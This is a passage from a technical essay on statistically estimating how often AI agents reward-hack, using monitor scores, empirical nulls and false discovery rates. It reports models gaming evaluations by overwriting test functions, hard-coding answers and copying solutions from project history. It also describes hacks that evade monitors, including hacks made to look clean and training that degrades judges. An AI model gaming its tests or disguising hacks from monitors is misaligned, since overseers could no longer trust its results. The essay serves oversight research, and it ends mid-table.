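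Roquain and Verzelen used pairs like this to prove a general limit. They assume n independent scores, of which all but k follow a normal curve (the null) with unknown mean and variance, while the other k can follow any distributions. They ask whether a procedure without knowledge of the null can keep the false discovery rate at or below its target and still find as many real cases as the Benjamini-Hochberg rule applied with the true null.

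The answer depends on how k compares with n/log n, where log is the natural logarithm. If k is much smaller, a simple procedure succeeds. It estimates the centre of the null as the median score and the width as the median distance to that centre divided by 0.674, then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg rule with that null. If k is much larger, no procedure can match the benchmark. Any procedure that reliably limits false discoveries will, on some data sets, have at least a 40% chance of finding no real cases, while the benchmark very probably finds many.

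Roquain and Verzelen proved that a procedure safe enough for data with many non-null cases must miss non-null cases in some data sets where they are rare, even though the simple recipe would have worked there.

The logarithm arises because the normal curve falls so steeply. A small error in the width has little effect near the centre but multiplies the number of false alarms expected far out, and larger data sets push the threshold further out. The limit is looser for curves with heavier tails. If the null has exponential tails and only its centre is unknown, a procedure can match the benchmark whenever k is a vanishing fraction of n.

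For 10,000 rollouts, n/log n is 1,086, or 11% of them. For a million, it is 7%. Roquain and Verzelen warn against applying these methods blindly when non-null cases are "of order 10%". But the theorem can't be used as a cut-off, because it compares orders of magnitude as n grows and leaves the constants unspecified. At any particular n, trouble could start at a share several times higher or lower. The theorem also covers the worst possible arrangement of non-null cases, such as hacks that score closer to the centre than honest rollouts do, which would be unusual for a monitor. An evaluator may therefore get a good estimate with 12% hacks but a poor one with 8%.

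### More rollouts help slowly

In *Comment*, a reply to Efron, Cai (2008) similarly objected that methods that fit the central peak rely on non-null cases being rare. When such cases are common, the estimates are generally inconsistent, meaning they don't settle on the right null even with unlimited data.

Jin and Cai proposed an alternative in *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects*. It uses Fourier analysis, which breaks the distribution of scores into waves of different frequencies. If the effects of the non-null cases are spread out smoothly, these cases contribute almost nothing at high frequencies, so the null can be estimated from those frequencies. *Optimal rates of convergence for estimating the null density* (2010) extends the approach to cases where the non-null fraction does not shrink as the data grow. Reward hacks may violate the smoothness assumption, because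 many rollouts may use the same exploit and get similar scores.

*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) removes that restriction. It assumes only that every non-null score is some true value plus the same normal noise that null scores have. The null can then be estimated even if nearly half the cases are non-null, whatever their true values. Without the shared noise, the null's centre can be estimated consistently only if the share of non-null cases shrinks to zero as the number of cases grows.

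Even with shared noise, adding cases improves the estimate of the centre slowly. If 10% of cases are non-null, Kotekal and Gao's formula implies that going from 10,000 cases to a million reduces the worst-case error by about a quarter. The error in an ordinary average would fall by a factor of ten.

It is doubtful whether a monitor meets the shared-noise condition. Wang and colleagues consider the condition reasonable when the wrong items enter the sample before measurement and the same well-understood instrument then measures everything, as in a well-run laboratory. They think analysts who see only the final data should not assume it. The same monitor scores every rollout, but its scores could easily vary more for honest rollouts than for hacks, or the reverse. The invented example breaks the condition because its scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 for honest rollouts and 1 for hacks.

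With shared noise, a guaranteed interval for the centre might shrink very slowly as rollouts accumulate. Wang and colleagues report that without shared noise, and with the width and the share of hacks unknown, no method can make the interval shrink.

### Testing which nulls fit

We can't learn much about a particular data set from worst cases, so Roquain and Verzelen also developed a diagnostic. It finds all the null distributions that are compatible with the scores, at a chosen level of confidence. It requires independent scores and an upper limit on the share of non-null cases, but the null doesn't have to be normal.

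Suppose the limit is 10%. For each candidate null, the method subtracts 90% of the candidate's cumulative distribution from the cumulative distribution of the scores. The remainder has to be a possible distribution for the other 10% of cases, so apart from sampling error, it can't decrease as the score rises and has to stay between 0 and 10%. The method discards every candidate that fails this test. The analyst then repeats the analysis with each remaining null and checks how much the results change.

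Roquain and Verzelen tried this on two simulated data sets of 10,000 scores, with a 10% limit and 90% confidence. In the first, the histogram with two readings, the surviving nulls covered a wide range. Some led to discoveries and others to none, so it was sensible to report nothing. In the second, the null was standard normal and the non-null cases followed N(3, 1). The surviving nulls were close together, and each gave at least 532 discoveries. In real data, they judged discoveries in a leukaemia study unsafe because none of the surviving nulls produced any. An HIV study supported at least some discoveries.

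An evaluator could calculate the true-hack share for each surviving null in the same way. In the monitor example, with the same settings and the centre fixed at 0, normal curves with standard deviations from about 1.04 to 1.31 would survive. If 9,000 rollouts are honest, these curves imply 18 to 99 false alarms and a true-hack share of 68% to 94%. Leaving the centre free would widen the range. The standard error in the last section was under 2 points, but it relied on assumptions about how hacks score, whereas the diagnostic allows hacks to have any scores as long as they make up at most 10% of rollouts.

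An evaluator who doesn't know whether 5% or 25% of rollouts are hacks can't get a trustworthy upper limit from the same scores, so that limit has to come from another source. Running the diagnostic with several limits would at least show how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

### Hacks that barely move the score

The zero assumption treats cases that score near the centre as null, but a hack that raises the monitor's score only slightly will often land there too. *Interpretation of local false discovery rates under the zero assumption* (Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh, 2024) shows what the standard estimates measure when such cases exist. In its model, each case's score is its true effect x plus standard normal noise, and a case is exactly null only if x is 0.

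Methods based on the zero assumption estimate the number of null cases from the height of the histogram at 0. A case with a small effect adds nearly as much height there as an exact null, so these methods count a case with effect x as only 1 − e^(−x²/2) of a non-null case.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Extent to which it counts as non-null |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 39% |
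| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 99% |

Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh treat these percentages as the probability that a case is "active". The local activity rate is the probability that a case with a given score is active. If effects are symmetric around 0, the usual estimator of the local false discovery rate instead estimates the probability that the case is inactive, which is never lower than the probability that it is exactly null.

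The probability of an exact null can differ greatly from the probability of inactivity. One simulation used 10,000 cases whose effects were mostly tiny but never exactly zero, so the probability of an exact null was 0 at every score. Three widely used programs, including Efron's locfdr, gave rates far above 0 that closely followed the probability of inactivity. No program could reliably avoid this without further assumptions, because once noise is added, a group of exact zeros is indistinguishable from a group of effects packed tightly around zero. But the probability of inactivity can be estimated almost as precisely as an ordinary average.

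For typical sparse effects, a case that scores 3 counts as inactive if its true effect is below roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation, so an estimated local rate of 20% at that score means about a 20% chance that the effect is negligible.

This matters for a monitor when some hacks are borderline. Suppose that 1,000 rollouts weaken a test in a way that might be an honest mistake, and that the monitor raises their scores by half a standard deviation. They would have the same effect on the centre of the histogram as about 118 blatant hacks and 882 honest rollouts. An evaluator who counts all 1,000 as hacks would therefore greatly underestimate prevalence. The estimated true-hack share would be less distorted, since few of these rollouts would pass a high threshold, but the ones that did would mostly look like false alarms.

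The opposite mistake is also possible, because an honest rollout that the monitor consistently scores as suspicious is active in this sense. The method estimates the share of flagged rollouts that the monitor scores differently from the bulk. Whether those rollouts fit a given definition of reward hacking can't be determined from the scores.

Efron faced the same choice with his HIV drug data, where the null depended on which effects he counted as interesting. He fitted a model in which about 61% of the drug-site pairs had no effect, 11% had large effects and 29% had moderate effects, with true values of −1.8, −1.1 or 2.4. If the moderate effects count as interesting, the null is the standard normal curve and about 174 of the 444 pairs are findings. If they don't, the null becomes roughly N(−0.34, 1.19²), almost the same as the one he had fitted to the central peak.

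Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh fixed the null at the standard normal curve and left open whether a fitted null has an equally simple interpretation. A fitted null can widen to include small effects, so even more borderline cases probably count as null.

### When hacks can only raise the score

Genes can be more active or less active in patients than in healthy people, so real effects appear at both ends of the histogram. But hacks should mostly appear at the high end of a monitor's scores. If a hack can only raise the score, the low end consists almost entirely of honest rollouts. In the monitor example, about 1,539 honest rollouts score −1.2 or less and 221 score −2.4 or less, while almost no hacks score that low. An evaluator can fit the null to these low scores and extend it upwards.

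Carpentier, Delattre and colleagues (2018) proved in *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection* that, in this one-sided case, an analyst can estimate the null from the data and still have a guarantee on the number of false discoveries. Roquain and Verzelen say this works even when half the cases are non-null, well beyond the limit in their own theorem. The histogram with two readings can't arise here, because both readings require hacks to lower the score as often as they raise it. Kotekal and Gao add that, with normal noise, the scores determine the centre of the null as long as some cases are null, though estimates of it may improve very slowly.

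The one-sided approach assumes that the low end of the honest scores predicts the high end, which it does if the null is normal or symmetric, and that hacks don't score lower than honest rollouts. The second assumption can fail. For example, o4-mini gave the rollout with the slowed clock a 0, treating a hack as good engineering. A few such cases would have little effect on the estimate, but a model that had learned to make its hacks look unusually clean could fill the low end with them. The fitted null would then be too wide, and the estimated true-hack share too low.

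If the evaluator assumes only that the null is symmetric around a known centre, the scores give only a lower bound on the true-hack share. The mirror method of Xiang and colleagues, described in the last section, gives such a bound because, apart from sampling error, it can overstate the false alarms but not understate them. They show that symmetry alone can't give a higher one, because some symmetric null always fits the scores and makes the bound exact. In one of their examples, 80% of cases are null, but a symmetric null containing 88% of cases fits the same data. The bound is close to the true share when hacks almost never get very low scores.

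The scores also give only a lower bound on prevalence, even if the evaluator knows the null exactly. Some hacks could score just like honest rollouts, and the histogram would be no different. The scores therefore give only a maximum for p0, which Patra and Sen's estimator targets. Efron calculated a maximum of 0.88 for the drug data, with a standard error of 0.024, assuming that non-null scores are more spread out than null ones. Under that assumption, at least about 12% of the pairs would be real effects.

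These bounds hold even when some hacks score like honest rollouts, but they can fail when honest rollouts score higher than the null predicts. For example, they count the 100 misread rollouts in the bump near 4 as hacks, which pushes the supposed minimum above the true share. To trust the minimum, an evaluator has to know how often honest rollouts get high scores, which is hard to tell from unlabeled scores because hacks score high too.

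## Do the scores of reward-hack monitors meet these conditions?

Several recent studies of monitors include rollouts whose true status is known, so we can check how honest rollouts and hacks score. The results mostly count against using the empirical null. Many monitors give nearly all honest rollouts the same rating, so there is no curve to fit. In the one set of published probe scores that lets us check the upper tail, honest rollouts get high scores far more often than a fitted normal curve predicts.

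### What monitors produce

The methods described so far need a numerical score for each rollout, preferably on a fine scale, but some monitors don't give one. In AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues ask monitors for a yes or no. They also pair each of their 1,505 cases of misbehaviour with a benign one, so the prevalence is 50% by design. In HackBench, a benchmark from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the monitor lists the commands it considers hacks. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score of 65 out of 100. F1 falls when a monitor misses hacks or lists commands that aren't hacks.

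Most scores come from judges and probes. A judge is an LLM that reads the rollout and rates it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) asked judges for a whole number from 0 (a genuine attempt) to 10 (a response aimed entirely at manipulating the evaluation). A probe is a small classifier that takes the internal activations of the model doing the task as input. The probes in that paper give any value between 0 and 1.

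*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a continuous score that needs no labels. The researchers cut off a model's written reasoning at various points, force the model to answer at each one, and estimate the reward it would get. A model that exploits a loophole can usually earn the reward after very little reasoning, so it scores high. An honest model with an easy task presumably scores high too.

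### How Hodoscope finds unusual actions

The tool in *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) looks for actions that are more common in one group of rollouts than in others, for example in one model's rollouts compared with other models' on the same benchmark. It doesn't score rollouts. A person decides whether the actions it finds are hacks.

1. It splits each rollout into single actions, such as running a command. An LLM summarises each action and its apparent purpose in two short lines, leaving out the names of files and libraries.
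2. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, with similar numbers for similar summaries. A method called t-SNE then places all the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
3. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions cover each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
4. The map shows in red where the difference is positive, and a reviewer opens some of the actions there. The tool can also produce a reading list, which favours actions with a large difference that lie far from those already listed.

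Commit0 is a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code. On Hodoscope's map of it, a red cluster for the model MiniMax-M2.5 turned out to be the model copying the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. Known hacks also turned up with Hodoscope on two other benchmarks. The first confirmed hack came on average at position 1, 3 or 4 on the three reading lists, compared with 6, 29 or 91 in random order.

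The tool therefore finds hacks quickly, but it doesn't estimate how many of the unusual actions are hacks. Zhong and colleagues describe the density difference as a visual guide, not a statistical test. The local false discovery rate is a ratio of densities, so a difference can't replace it. For example, the target group and the other groups might have densities of 10 and 8 at one spot on the map, and 2.1 and 0.1 at another. The difference is 2 at both spots, but if the other groups are honest and the target group's honest actions are spread like theirs, about 80% of the target group's actions are honest at the first spot and about 5% at the second. Stretching part of the map, as t-SNE does, also changes density differences but not ratios.

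An evaluator could calculate the ratio instead, but it would apply to actions, not whole rollouts. It would also miss any hack that the comparison groups use equally often, a weakness Zhong and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

### Does a high score mean hacking?

Hodoscope is designed not to distinguish hacks from harmless oddities, such as a preference for an unusual way of debugging. Monitors built to detect hacking also react to other things.

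Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent checks orders against delivery records and can inflate its score. One way to do so is to add extra orders to the report and complete those. A small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 rollouts that used this trick and none of 25 honest rollouts that left the same number of orders unfinished. But all 25 explanations wrongly described the agent as removing required orders. The monitor seems to have reacted to any change in the list of orders. When Kezendirane added a summary of what each action had changed, the monitor also flagged 15 of the 25 honest rollouts.

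Wong and colleagues monitored coding tasks with a probe trained on other data to detect deception. They set its most lenient threshold to wrongly flag 10% of the honest responses in that data. In one training run at a lenient threshold, the model never hacked, but the probe initially flagged about 60% of its responses. An evaluator who trusted the 10% figure would have estimated that 83% of the flagged responses were hacks (1 − 10/60), when none were.

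An empirical null, which Efron designed for this kind of problem, might have prevented this error. If 60% of honest z-values exceed 1.28 when only 10% should, the whole peak has probably moved to about 1.5, and a curve fitted to the peak would move with it.

### Are honest rollouts one group?

Honest rollouts include successes and failures, and if the scores of these two groups follow different normal distributions, the combined scores are not normal. Suppose a batch of 10,000 rollouts contains no hacks. The scores of 8,000 honest successes follow N(0, 1), and those of 2,000 honest failures follow N(2, 1). A normal curve fitted at the top of the combined peak would be about N(0.08, 1.08²), with p0 at 0.90. It would predict 31 honest rollouts with scores of 3 or more, but there would be 328, nearly all of them failures. The evaluator would report that 91% of these 328 rollouts were true hacks,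 when the correct share is 0%.

Kezendirane measured a much smaller gap. Among 275 honest rollouts by a small agent, the Llama 3.1 8B monitor flagged 48% of the failures and 35% of the successes. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, their means are about a third of a standard deviation apart, and the mixture is almost indistinguishable from a single normal curve. In another set, a more capable monitor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged one of 35 honest failures and none of nine honest successes. These results come from one artificial task with small agents, but they suggest that honest failures are a smaller problem than I would have guessed from the invented example.

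Failed hacks are a bigger problem. Jiang and colleagues trained some monitors to recognise any attempt at a hack and others to recognise only successful hacks, counting failed attempts as honest. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, it attempted a hack in 2,478 rollouts but succeeded in only 333. Monitors trained on successes scored an attempt higher than an honest rollout on the same problem between 13% and 65% of the time, depending on the monitor. For monitors trained on attempts, the figure was about 95% or more.

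If the evaluator counts attempted hacks as hacks, the one-sided method can't be used with a monitor trained on successful hacks, because failed attempts would get low scores.

Some rollouts are hard to classify as either hacks or non-hacks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave three coding agents 145 programming problems with clear tests. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, hard-coded test answers on 2.1% of the problems and wrote "heuristic" solutions on another 20.7%. Heuristic solutions handle many of the test cases without solving the general problem, and the paper classes them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. When borderline cases outnumber hacks by about ten to one, as they do here, the estimate depends largely on how the monitor scores the borderline cases.

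### Are hacks rare?

Hacks are rare in some settings and very common in others. Some of the rates below include failed attempts.

| Setting | Rollouts with a hack |
|---|---|
| EvilGenie, 145 clear problems, three agents | 0.7–2.1% |
| EvilGenie, nine ambiguous problems, three agents | 22–44% |
| Kezendirane's order task, 3B agent | 1.4% |
| Kezendirane's order task, 8B agent | 23% |
| Jiang and colleagues, read-only tests, neutral prompt | 0.9% |
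| Jiang and colleagues, editable tests, milder prompt | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-4B before training with a loophole | 0.09% |
| Qwen3-4B after training with a loophole | about 79% |

The opportunity to hack seems to matter a great deal. EvilGenie's ambiguous problems have tests that reject some correct answers, so an honest agent may be unable to pass. Jiang and colleagues found that the agent took shortcuts in 16.3% of rollouts when their prompt for editable tests included the words "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", and in 19.5% after they removed those words.

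Training can move a model from one end of the range to the other. The last two rows come from an early version of the coding environment in which Wong and colleagues later tested their monitors. In that environment, a response could overwrite the function meant to test it. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the model hacked about 79% of the time on evaluation problems. In another 14% of cases, it overwrote the function even though its solution was correct.

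When 79% of rollouts are hacks, the main peak of the scores consists of hacks. Suppose the invented monitor from the earlier sections scores 7,900 hacks and 2,100 honest rollouts. It flags 6,659 rollouts, and all but 13 are hacks, so the true-hack share is 99.8%. The main peak is now at 4, and fitting the null to it would mean treating hacks as the ordinary cases and estimating the share at 0.2%. An evaluator would probably notice a peak so high on the scale. The problem would be harder to notice at hack rates of 30% or 40%, which a model also passes through as its rate rises to 79%.

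### Do some hacks score like honest work?

On coding tasks, Qwen3 235B, one of Wong and colleagues' judges, rated 33% of hacks and 96.5% of honest solutions below 3 out of 10. A prevalence estimate based on these ratings would therefore miss up to a third of the hacks.

Monitors can be even worse at detecting unfamiliar hacks. Gemini gave a score of 0.10 or less to each of the first five rollouts that padded the report with extra orders, and flagged none of the 25 in a later replication. Its explanations usually described the extra orders correctly but treated the rollout as an unfinished task. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of an agent that looked up the answer in a project's history. The judge labelled the lookup "a routine investigation step" and detected the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

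Training against a monitor pushes more hacks towards the middle of the score range. When Wong and colleagues penalised responses that a judge flagged, the share of hacks followed by an explanation of the code rose from 5% to 29%, and hacks with such explanations were missed slightly more often. In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%.

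### Turning scores into z-values

An evaluator with some known honest rollouts can convert any score by ranking it against theirs. If n honest rollouts are available and k of them score at least as high as the new one, then

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1),

and the z-value is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area above it. With 1,000 honest rollouts, about as many as METR reviewed for MALT, p can't fall below 1/1,001, so no z-value can exceed 3.09.

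*GridAnchor* (2026) uses this kind of ranking to check claims by AI agents that manage energy systems. It ranks each claim against clean claims of the same class and then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. According to the paper, the ranking can go wrong after seasonal drift or a change of agent. A change of prompt can cause the same problem for monitors. When Jiang and colleagues switched to a neutral prompt on read-only problems, the honest scores from two of their six detectors fell by about 0.8 standard deviations, while those from the other four moved by less than 0.2.

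Scores also need adjusting for the task. When Jiang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to act as a judge, it scored a random hack above a random honest rollout 92% of the time, but this fell to an average of 79% when both came from the same problem. Part of the judge's apparent skill therefore came from differences between problems. Ranking each rollout against honest rollouts on the same task corrects for this.

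Without labels, the evaluator could subtract the typical score of all rollouts on the task, but this can hide the hacks. If most rollouts on a task are hacks, the typical score is a hack's score, and subtracting it leaves the hacks with scores near zero. In the data with editable tests, three problems account for 80% of the successful hacks, or about 89 hacks per problem, while the average problem had only 80 rollouts.

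Scores can also depend on response length. Wong and colleagues dropped simpler probes partly because the probes' scores depended heavily on it. An evaluator can model how the score changes with length and subtract the predicted score from the actual one. The model should be fitted to honest rollouts alone, because hacks may be unusually short. For example, MiniMax-M2.5's runs on Commit0 took 376 seconds while it could copy the answers and 1,404 seconds once it no longer could.

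None of these adjustments guarantees that the scores follow a normal curve. Wong and colleagues report how often their deception probe wrongly flagged honest coding solutions at three thresholds, which is enough for a rough check. The last column gives the values from a normal curve on the log-odds scale, fitted to match the first two rows exactly.

| Probe threshold | Log-odds | Honest solutions flagged | Normal curve |
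|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | −0.90 | 39.7% | 39.7% |
| 0.48 | −0.08 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.8% | 0.014% |

Honest solutions pass the top threshold more than 50 times as often as the fitted curve predicts. About eight of the roughly 1,000 honest solutions in the test set passed, where the curve predicts none. The probe catches 13% of hacks at that threshold. If 5% of solutions were hacks, 46% of the flagged solutions would be hacks, but an evaluator using the curve would report 99%. The tail of the scores might follow the curve more closely if the probe were trained on more relevant data.

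### What ties and ceilings do to the fitted curve

Another problem is that judges give many rollouts the same rating. Mild rounding does limited harm. Suppose honest scores follow the standard normal curve and the monitor rounds them to whole numbers. Fitting a parabola to the logarithms of the counts at −1, 0 and 1 gives a width of 1.04 instead of 1. The error is larger at the threshold. Ratings of 3 or more cover every score from 2.5 upwards, so 62 of 10,000 honest rollouts get them, but the fitted curve predicts only 20 above 3. Measuring the area from 2.5 instead gives 82, which is closer to 62.

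Real judges bunch their ratings far more than this. With a threshold of 1 out of 10, the judge Kimi K2.5 flagged 4.7% of honest coding solutions, so the other 95% must have received exactly 0. Those identical ratings have no spread to measure. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* notes that its own method and Efron's both assume a null that is symmetric around its centre. That is impossible when the centre is the lowest possible rating. The evaluator could break the ties at random to get a smooth bell shape, but that shape would come from the random numbers and couldn't be used to estimate how often honest rollouts get high ratings.

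The prompt alone can cause extreme bunching. In a pilot for Kezendirane's study, one prompt led the Llama 3.1 8B monitor to give all 90 of its judgements a score of 0.8.

Ties at the top of the scale are the most serious problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the maximum rating of 10 to 84% of the hacks in the coding test set, but also to 11% of the honest solutions. If 5% of all solutions were hacks, only 29% of those rated 10 would be hacks. A null fitted near 0 would predict almost no honest solutions at 10, so the estimated share of hacks would be close to 100%. The evaluator also can't exclude these honest solutions by raising the threshold, because they already have the maximum rating.

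Averaging several judges' ratings, as CAISI does, gives a finer scale but would not remove errors that the judges share. The parallel falls in accuracy during training suggest that judges do share some errors.

### A test that existing data would allow

No published study appears to have tested local false discovery rates on a reward-hack monitor. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates prevalence without labels, but it uses repeated LLM judgements of the same items instead of the shape of a score distribution, and it doesn't cover reward hacks.

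Jiang and colleagues have released 173,561 labelled rollouts, which would allow a direct test of these conditions. The test split has 40,552 rollouts, of which 7,944 contain an attempted hack. They have not yet released their fitted detectors, so a researcher would have to score the rollouts with another monitor.

The simplest version uses only batches of honest rollouts. Any hack the method reports is then an error, so the results show how well the fitted null predicts the upper tail. The researcher could next add enough hacks to make up 1%, 5%, 10% or 30% of each batch, hide the labels and compare the estimated true-hack share with the real one. To check the local rate, the researcher could see whether about one in five rollouts with an estimated rate near 20% is honest. These tests are worth repeating with the theoretical null, the fitted normal null and the mirror method, and with failed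 attempts counted first as hacks and then as honest. Each batch should keep all rollouts on the same problem together, because their scores may be related.

Errors in the labels would limit the test at low prevalence. If 1% of the rollouts labelled honest were really hacks, a batch meant to contain 1% hacks would contain about 2%. The prompts that invited shortcuts may also have made the hacks unusually blatant.

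Wong and colleagues' open-source coding environment avoids both problems. A program can check whether a response overwrote the test function, and the hacks emerge in training without a prompt that asks for them. Because the hacking rate climbs from near zero during a run, a researcher could apply the method at each stage and find the prevalence at which its estimates become unreliable.

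## What happens when the scores are correlated?

When scores are correlated, they tend to be high or low together. A batch can then contain two or three times as many high scores as the null distribution predicts, even if every honest rollout follows that distribution exactly. The estimated share of true hacks depends on the predicted number of false alarms. That prediction is still right on average over many batches, but it can be badly wrong for the one batch the evaluator has.

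### How a shared factor changes the null

Suppose that each honest score, measured in standard deviations, has two parts. One is independent noise. The other is a factor F with a single value for the whole batch, such as how strictly the monitor happens to read terse code. The factor raises half of the scores and lowers the other half:

score = ±√ρ·F + √(1 − ρ)·noise.

If F and the noise are standard normal, each score is standard normal over many batches, and any two scores have a correlation of ρ or −ρ. But a single batch has only one value of F, so the variance of its honest scores is

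σ0² = 1 + ρ(F² − 1).

The honest scores are less spread out than the standard normal curve when F is close to 0, and more spread out when F is far from 0 in either direction.

Efron generalizes this result to σ0² = 1 + √2·A, where A is a random quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation α, the root-mean-square correlation between pairs of scores. (In the example above, α is ρ, and √2 comes from the standard deviation of F².) He estimated α at 0.153 for one breast cancer data set, about the same as if the genes formed ten independent groups with a correlation of 0.5 within each group.

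If A is 0.153, σ0 rises only from 1 to 1.10, but the number of honest cases scoring 3 or more, out of 10,000, rises from 13 or 14 to about 32. If A is −0.153, σ0 is 0.89 and only three or four would score that high. Efron found even stronger correlation in an HIV data set, enough to explain a central peak only three-quarters as wide as theory predicts.

Efron then simulated 1,000 data sets with this amount of correlation. Each had 2,700 null cases, all individually standard normal, and 300 real effects centred on 2.5. He applied the Benjamini-Hochberg rule with a 10% limit and the theoretical null. The false discovery proportion averaged 0.091, which is within the limit. But it averaged 0.03 in the 5% of data sets with the narrowest central spread and 0.29 in the 5% with the widest.

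An analyst can partly predict the error from the width of the histogram's peak. If the peak is unusually wide, the analyst has good reason to think that more than 10% of the discoveries are false, even though 10% is correct as an average over many possible data sets.

### The average barely moves, but single data sets do

Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, explains this pattern with an exact identity. Let q be the limit given to the Benjamini-Hochberg rule and p0 the fraction of cases that are null. Then, in any data set,

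false discovery proportion = q · p0 · L,

where L is the fraction of null cases that actually fall beyond the threshold, divided by the fraction that the theoretical null predicts. The proof is short. If the null predicts a fraction t beyond the threshold, the rule's threshold satisfies N·t = q·R, where N is the number of cases and R the number selected. The number of false discoveries is N·p0·L·t. Dividing this by R = N·t/q gives the identity.

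The same reasoning applies to an evaluator with a fixed threshold. If p0 is right, the actual false discovery proportion is L times the estimate. In a batch where L is 2, an evaluator who estimates 15% false alarms actually has 30%.

At any fixed threshold, L averages 1 whatever the correlation, because each null score has the right distribution on its own. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule chooses its threshold from the data, so the average of L can move away from 1, but only if L and the threshold vary together. In most designs they vary together in a helpful way, because when extra null cases land in the tail, the rule selects more cases and moves to a more lenient threshold, where L is less inflated.

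Sun worked out the size of both effects for weak correlation. At a root-mean-square correlation of 0.1, the average typically moves by about 1% of its nominal value, q·p0, while the standard deviation across data sets is about 60% of that value. The table below shows his simulation results as percentages. The simulations used 10,000 cases, a tenth of them real, and a 10% limit, so the nominal value is 9%.

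| Root-mean-square correlation | Average false discovery proportion | Standard deviation across data sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.1 points |
| 0.07 | 8.9% | 3.8 points |
| 0.10 | 9.0% | 5.2 points |
| 0.14 | 8.9% | 7.3 points |

These results are for two-sided tests, which select extreme scores at both ends. If all the honest scores shift up slightly, a two-sided test gains false alarms at the top and loses about as many at the bottom. A monitor flags only high scores, so nothing offsets the gain. Suppose every pair of honest scores has a correlation of 0.01 and the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations from the centre. The number of false alarms would vary by about 5% from batch to batch in a two-sided test, but by about 28% for a monitor.

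Collecting more rollouts doesn't remove this variation. Delattre and Roquain (2010), in *On the false discovery proportion convergence under Gaussian equi-correlation*, studied the case where every pair of scores has the same small correlation ρ. The gap between the false discovery proportion and its average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of scores or 1/ρ, whichever is smaller. If ρ is 0.01, 1/ρ is 100, so increasing the batch beyond a few hundred rollouts helps very little.

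Some statisticians took the variation between data sets as a reason to distrust the whole approach. Sun and Stephens (2018), in *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*, cite a 2005 paper by Qiu and colleagues among those showing that the proportion in an individual data set can be far from its nominal level. Efron calls Qiu and colleagues' view of correlation in gene studies "gloomier" than his own. He thinks statisticians can detect the problem from the width of the central peak and correct for it. His formula for the local false discovery rate also doesn't require independent scores. He says correlation makes the estimates less accurate but not inconsistent, provided the null is right.

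The empirical null can correct much of the error that correlation causes, but only when the fitted curve can match the shape of the distortion.

### Estimating the error in one data set

Sun and Stephens developed a program, cashr, that estimates the distortion. They treat correlated null scores as independent draws from a curve that differs from one data set to the next. The curve is the standard normal plus a weighted sum of its derivatives:

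- The first derivative shifts the curve and the third skews it.
- The second and fourth widen or narrow it.
- Later ones add finer detail, and their weights are usually small, because the typical size of each weight depends on a higher power of the correlations.

The program fits the first ten weights together with the distribution of real effects. It penalises large weights on the higher even-numbered derivatives, and it doesn't need information about which cases are correlated.

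Sun tested the estimate on 1,000 data sets with realistic correlation. The noise came from GTEx, a public collection of measurements on human tissue. For each data set, he compared two random groups of five liver samples across 10,000 genes, so any apparent difference was noise. He then added real effects to a random tenth of the genes and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg rule with a 10% limit. The false discovery proportion averaged 8.0%, under the limit, but its standard deviation was 12.8 percentage points.

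The estimate from cashr had a correlation of 0.96 with the true proportion. Its typical error was 5.2 points, compared with 12.8 for the nominal figure. The estimate tends to be too high. In the worst fifth of the data sets, the true proportion averaged 27% and the estimate 34%. When Sun used the actual noise in the identity instead of the estimated noise, the correlation with the true proportion rose to 0.999.

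In a leukaemia study of 7,128 genes, the same rule with a 10% limit selects 1,579. Sun estimates that 81% of the genes are null and that null genes passed the threshold 6.6 times as often as the theoretical null predicts. Multiplying 0.10, 0.81 and 6.6 gives an estimated false discovery proportion of 0.54, so about 850 of the 1,579 discoveries would be false, though the true number is unknown.

An evaluator couldn't run cashr directly on a monitor's raw scores, because cashr assumes that each null score is standard normal on its own. Only a set of known honest rollouts could provide evidence for that assumption. Sun and Stephens also warn that cashr may be unreliable if the test scores are badly calibrated.

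### When a fitted null helps

An empirical null works well when the shared factor moves all the honest scores in the same direction. If a judge is slightly harsher in one batch, the whole peak moves up and the fitted curve moves with it. The peak is still a normal curve, so the fit still predicts its tail correctly.

It works less well when the factor pushes scores in opposite directions. The table applies both cases to the invented monitor from the earlier sections, with 9,700 honest rollouts, 300 hacks and a threshold of 3. The fixed null is N(0, 1.2²), which an evaluator might have measured on earlier batches. The fitted null comes from truncated maximum likelihood, using scores between −2 and 2. The hacks' scores stay the same throughout.

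| Effect of the shared factor on honest scores | False alarms | True-hack share | Estimate with the fixed null | Estimate with the fitted null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Raises them all by 0.38 | 103 | 71% | 83% | 71% |
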